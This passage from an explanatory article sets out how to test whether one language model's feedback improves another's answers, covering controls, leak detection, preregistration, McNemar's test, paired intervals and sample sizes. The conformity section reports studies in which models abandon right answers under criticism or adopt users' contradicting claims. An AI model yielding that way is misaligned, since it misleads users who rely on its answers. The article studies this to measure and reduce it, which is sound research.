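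But models don't necessarily give a source the right weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy. With two options, a rational solver should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. Gemma gave opposing advice more weight than this rule justifies. It also changed its answer less often when it could see its first choice (13.1% of the time) than when it couldn't (32.5%).

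Trust in the source therefore explains much of how recent leading models respond to feedback, but small models also overreact to criticism itself. If the solver is never told how reliable the critic is, the experiment can't distinguish a gullible solver from one that makes a sensible assumption about the critic's reliability.

### Accepting only some revisions

A developer could keep the first answer unless the revision meets some condition, but such a rule always risks blocking corrections. In the earlier example of 100 questions, feedback corrected 8 answers and spoiled 3, for a net gain of 5. Suppose a rule blocks 2 of the 3 losses and 4 of the 8 corrections. The net gain falls to 3, even though the rule blocks a larger share of the losses than of the corrections. A rule does better than accepting every revision only if it blocks more losses than corrections, and better than keeping every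 first answer only if it lets through more corrections than losses.

Zhang tested rules of this kind in the study of models revising their own answers, using a classifier to decide whether to ask for a revision based on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. The last two rows use Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from stated correlations.

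| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Revise selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

The classifier turned a loss into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B but gave up the whole 27.6-point gain available to Qwen3-Coder. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every classifier was scored on questions separate from those used to build it.

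A model's initial confidence only weakly predicts whether it will abandon a right answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, when a right answer that a typical model abandoned is compared with one that it kept, the model's initial confidence was lower for the abandoned answer only about 62% of the time. In Lee's long-reply test, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

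Making the solver more stubborn has a similar drawback. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a claim that contradicted their first answer, using true claims for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the rate rose to only 27% for Opus but to 98% for Sonnet. Telling models not to give in to the user also made them less responsive to trustworthy sources.

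Training a model to keep right answers under pressure can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way. On a set of fact-checking questions, the share of right answers it abandoned fell by 33 points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence fell by about 50 points. This trade-off can be avoided. When they trained four models both to resist pressure and to use evidence, the models improved at resisting pressure and at using evidence in at least one format in 10 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

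The most promising condition is a check that doesn't depend on the critic or on the solver's confidence. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that six methods of reducing conformity all also made models less open to correct advice. Models conformed most when they could not independently check their answer. On the jacket question, a program that multiplies 80 by 0.75 and 0.9 would show that $54 is right, so the solver could reject a mistaken complaint about $54 but still accept a correction if it had answered $52.

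Many questions have no such check. A developer could then require the feedback to give reasons, but in Ni's experiment false reasons turned a fifth of the solver's right answers into wrong ones, even with its full reasoning in view. A developer could also choose a reviewer by its record. In Bui and Mai's example, 58% of GPT-5.4-mini's changes that affected correctness were corrections, compared with 45% of Haiku 4.5's. A developer can estimate this share with reference answers for only a sample of the questions on which the reviewer changed the answer.

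## What does a complete test look like?

The design below tests whether one model's comments make another model's second answers more accurate than a neutral request to check its first answers would. It assumes one round of feedback and short answers that a program can mark.

### Before the first answer

The experimenter first writes down a claim that names the models, the kind of question and the control, such as "On new word problems, comments from model F raise the accuracy of model S's second answers by more than a neutral review does." Nine countries and the European Union give similar advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They tell evaluators to define what is being measured before developing or running a test, partly because the definition limits what evaluators can claim from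 the results.

The questions should be new, so that neither model has memorised the answers, and hard enough that the solver gets a fair number wrong. A separate pilot set lets the experimenter find faults without touching the main questions. Verma caught four faults that would each have produced a plausible but wrong number, including a program that stripped the indentation from answers and a token limit that affected only one condition.

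To support a claim about deployment, a test gives the feedback model the question and the solver's answer, but nothing computed from the answer key. The experimenter saves every prompt sent to the feedback model.

If the feedback has to draw on known answers, they can come from other questions. In *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether steps of mathematical reasoning were sound, and a program gave it written feedback on how its judgements differed from those of experts. The feedback was mainly that the model was too strict. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, and feedback from 1,000 separate steps worked about as well as feedback from the whole collection.

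The same experiment shows why the mix of right and wrong cases matters. About 92% of the test steps were sound, so almost any change towards leniency would have raised the score. On a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%.

### One set of first answers

The solver answers each question once, and the experimenter uses these saved answers in every condition. Every condition therefore starts with the same right and wrong answers, and differences between conditions can arise only in the second turn. In the fresh-sample condition, the solver doesn't see its saved answer, but the experimenter still uses it to count corrections and losses.

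The solver gets a second turn after every answer, right or wrong, so it can't infer from receiving a message whether its answer was correct. The answer format, token limit and randomness setting stay the same across conditions.

| Rival explanation | Condition or check that tests it |
|---|---|
| The solver had another try | Fresh sample, with only the question in the prompt |
| It had a chance to reconsider | Neutral review of its first answer |
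| It learned only whether its answer seemed right | The feedback model's verdict, without its comments |
| It responded to the form of feedback | Placebo feedback, here a comment written for another question |
| It repaired the format | A count of unreadable answers in both turns, in every condition |
| It copied the answer | A leak detector on every message, with flagged corrections counted as failures |
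| It got help with this question only | A near-transfer question, with the feedback hidden |
| The system used more computation | As many fresh answers as the same tokens allow, combined by majority vote |

The transfer test is needed only to support a claim that the solver learned a method. The last row uses a majority vote because developers without an answer key can't tell which of several attempts is right.

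Two further conditions check the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and includes cases with a known effect, which the test should detect. Similarly, a feedback experiment could run the neutral review twice and add a condition in which the message states the right answer. If the results of the two neutral runs differ by more than chance would explain, or stating the answer doesn't help, something is probably wrong with the prompts or the grading program.

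### Marking and registration

The grading program receives the final answers in random order, without condition labels. If a person or a model grades the answers, the experimenter also has to remove remarks like "as you pointed out", which reveal that the solver received feedback. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same criteria and graders throughout, and checking automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample.

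Before the main run, the experimenter registers a dated plan that states the main comparison, the number of questions, the statistical test, and how unreadable answers and flagged leaks will count. *FutureBench* (2026), a study of how models handle false information in their prompts, names one comparison as primary and labels all the others exploratory. The plan can change later, as long as the change is recorded. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) fixed its comparisons in writing before the main run, amended the plan a day later and reported both dates.

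Registration also makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. Verma registered in advance what would count against each hypothesis, and the results refuted both hypotheses about feedback.

### An invented run

Suppose a solver answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. This example uses invented numbers and, for brevity, only three of the conditions.

| Second turn | Corrected, of 300 | Lost, of 700 | Right afterwards | Net gain (points) |
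|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral review | 60 (20%) | 42 (6%) | 718 | +1.8 |
| Feedback written for other questions | 54 (18%) | 70 (10%) | 684 | −1.6 |
| Real feedback | 135 (45%) | 35 (5%) | 800 | +10.0 |

Accuracy rises by 10.0 points with real feedback and by 1.8 with the neutral review, so the feedback-specific gain is 8.2 points. Of these, 7.5 points come from extra corrections (135 instead of 60) and 0.7 from fewer losses (35 instead of 42).

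Real feedback beats mismatched feedback by 11.6 points, but partly because the mismatched comments made some answers worse. The neutral review is therefore a better baseline for measuring the size of the gain. The placebo result still shows that the form of feedback alone didn't produce the gain.

Suppose a leak detector finds that 30 of the 135 corrections followed a message that stated the answer. Counting these as failures leaves 770 right answers and lowers the gain over the neutral review from 8.2 points to 5.2. The feedback model in this run had no answer key, so a developer who only wants right answers can fairly use 8.2 points. But someone who claims that the solver can act on guidance should use 5.2.

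### McNemar's test

To find out whether chance could explain the 8.2 points, the experimenter compares the two conditions question by question:

| | Right after neutral review | Wrong after neutral review |
|---|---|---|
| Right after real feedback | 670 | 130 |
| Wrong after real feedback | 48 | 152 |

McNemar's test uses only the 178 questions on which the two conditions gave different results, because the other 822 don't show which condition is better. If real feedback were no better or worse than a neutral review, each of the 178 would be equally likely to favour either condition. About 89 would then favour real feedback, with a standard deviation of about 7. The actual number is 130.

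A common form of the test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses to compare models, is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts of questions on which the conditions differ (this c is not the correction rate). Here χ² = 81²/178 = 36.9. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 36.9 would occur less than once in a hundred million runs.

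When few questions differ, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a repair method fixes 8 of 20 cases and breaks 1. In nine coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, has a probability of 20/512, or 3.9%. The free program that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci* switches to the exact calculation when fewer than 25 questions differ.

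The 135 corrections and 35 losses under real feedback are the wrong counts for this test because they come from comparing the second answers with the first ones instead of with the control.

### The size of the gain

A significance test doesn't show how large the gain is, so the experimenter also needs an interval. Give each question a score of 1 if it is right only with real feedback, −1 if it is right only with the neutral review, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the feedback-specific gain:

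(130 − 48)/1,000 = 0.082

The squared scores are 1 for the 178 differing questions and 0 for the rest, so their average is 0.178. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

0.178 − 0.082² = 0.171

The standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between sets of 1,000 questions, is √(0.171/1,000) = 0.0131. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the gain is 8.2 ± 2.6 points, or roughly 5.6 to 10.8. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would widen the interval to ± 3.7, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing the scores by question.

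Counting the 30 flagged corrections as failures gives a gain of 5.2 points, with a margin of ±2.4 to ±2.8 points depending on how many of those 30 questions were also right after the neutral review. Even with the larger margin, the gain stays clearly above zero.

These intervals apply to questions similar to the ones in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. The ± 2.6 interval is appropriate for the usual claim about the wider population, provided the 1,000 questions are a fair sample of it. It would be too wide for a claim about only those 1,000 questions, because it includes uncertainty about which questions ended up in the set.

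### Repeated samples and grouped questions

A solver may answer the same question differently on a second run. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* includes a set of 18 flawed cases on which Claude Opus 5 found 9 flaws in one run and 8 in the next. The model gave the same verdict both times on only 11 of the 18 cases, even though the totals were similar.

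Taking several second answers per question in every condition reduces this noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The experimenter averages the scores for each question and calculates the paired interval from the 198 averages. Treating the 1,980 answers as separate questions would make the result look far more certain than it is. McNemar's test needs a single right or wrong result per question, so it can't be used on the averages. Miller advises against lowering the solver's randomness setting to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test.

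Related questions cause a similar problem. Suppose the 1,000 questions are really 250 templates with four sets of numbers each. If a comment helps with one version, it will probably help with the other three, so the set contains less information than 1,000 unrelated questions. With groups of size m and a correlation r between the scores within a group, the variance is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)r

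If r is 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9 and the interval widens from ± 2.6 to ± 3.5 points. When the groups are uneven, the experimenter can instead draw whole groups at random many times, recalculate the gain each time and see how much it varies.

The correction can be much larger on real data. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated that separating two models on a test with 14 subjects would take 432 questions if the questions were independent, but 13,621 after accounting for the subjects. The number rose because the difference between the models was concentrated in a few subjects.

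### Several comparisons

Each additional comparison adds a chance of a false positive, and four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and found at least one "significant" difference in 19% of runs. On real results from six models, 5 of 15 comparisons were significant before correction for multiple comparisons and 3 afterwards.

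Holm's method is a simple correction for multiple comparisons. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed) has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. Testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The correction has to cover every comparison in the family, including any the experimenter doesn't report.

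A claim that feedback beats both the neutral review and the placebo needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If each comparison is tested at the 5% level, feedback that is no better than one of these controls has at most a 5% chance of passing that comparison, and so at most a 5% chance of passing both. A correction is needed when success in any one of several comparisons would count as a positive result.

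### How many questions?

The number of questions depends on the smallest gain worth detecting, δ, and on the share of questions, d, where the two conditions give different results. Kotawala gives a formula that, for right-or-wrong answers, becomes

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ. A pilot can be used to estimate d. If d is 17.8%, as in the invented run, the test needs about 200 questions to detect a gain of 8.2 points, 550 for 5 points, 1,540 for 3 points and 3,500 for 2 points. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated and that there is one main comparison.

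With 1,000 questions, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 3.7 points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. If it finds no significant difference, the confidence interval will show that feedback could still improve scores by 2 or 3 points, which is lost if the result is reported only as "not significant".

Many standard calculators assume that each condition has its own questions, so they can give the wrong sample size here. Kotawala tried five formulas and programs on a case that needed 1,028 questions. Three gave 515 when their output was adjusted for pairing in a natural but mistaken way. Using the formula above with d from a pilot avoids this problem.

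### What to report

- The registered claim and plan, with the date and reason for any change
- The models, prompts and settings, and everything the feedback model saw
- The number of answers corrected and lost in every condition, along with first accuracy
- The number of questions on which real feedback and each control gave different results, in each direction, with a 95% interval for the gain
- Unreadable answers in both turns, and the gain with flagged leaks counted as failures
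- The number of answers per question, any groups of related questions, and the tokens used in each condition
- A file with the result for every question in every condition, so that others can repeat the analysis
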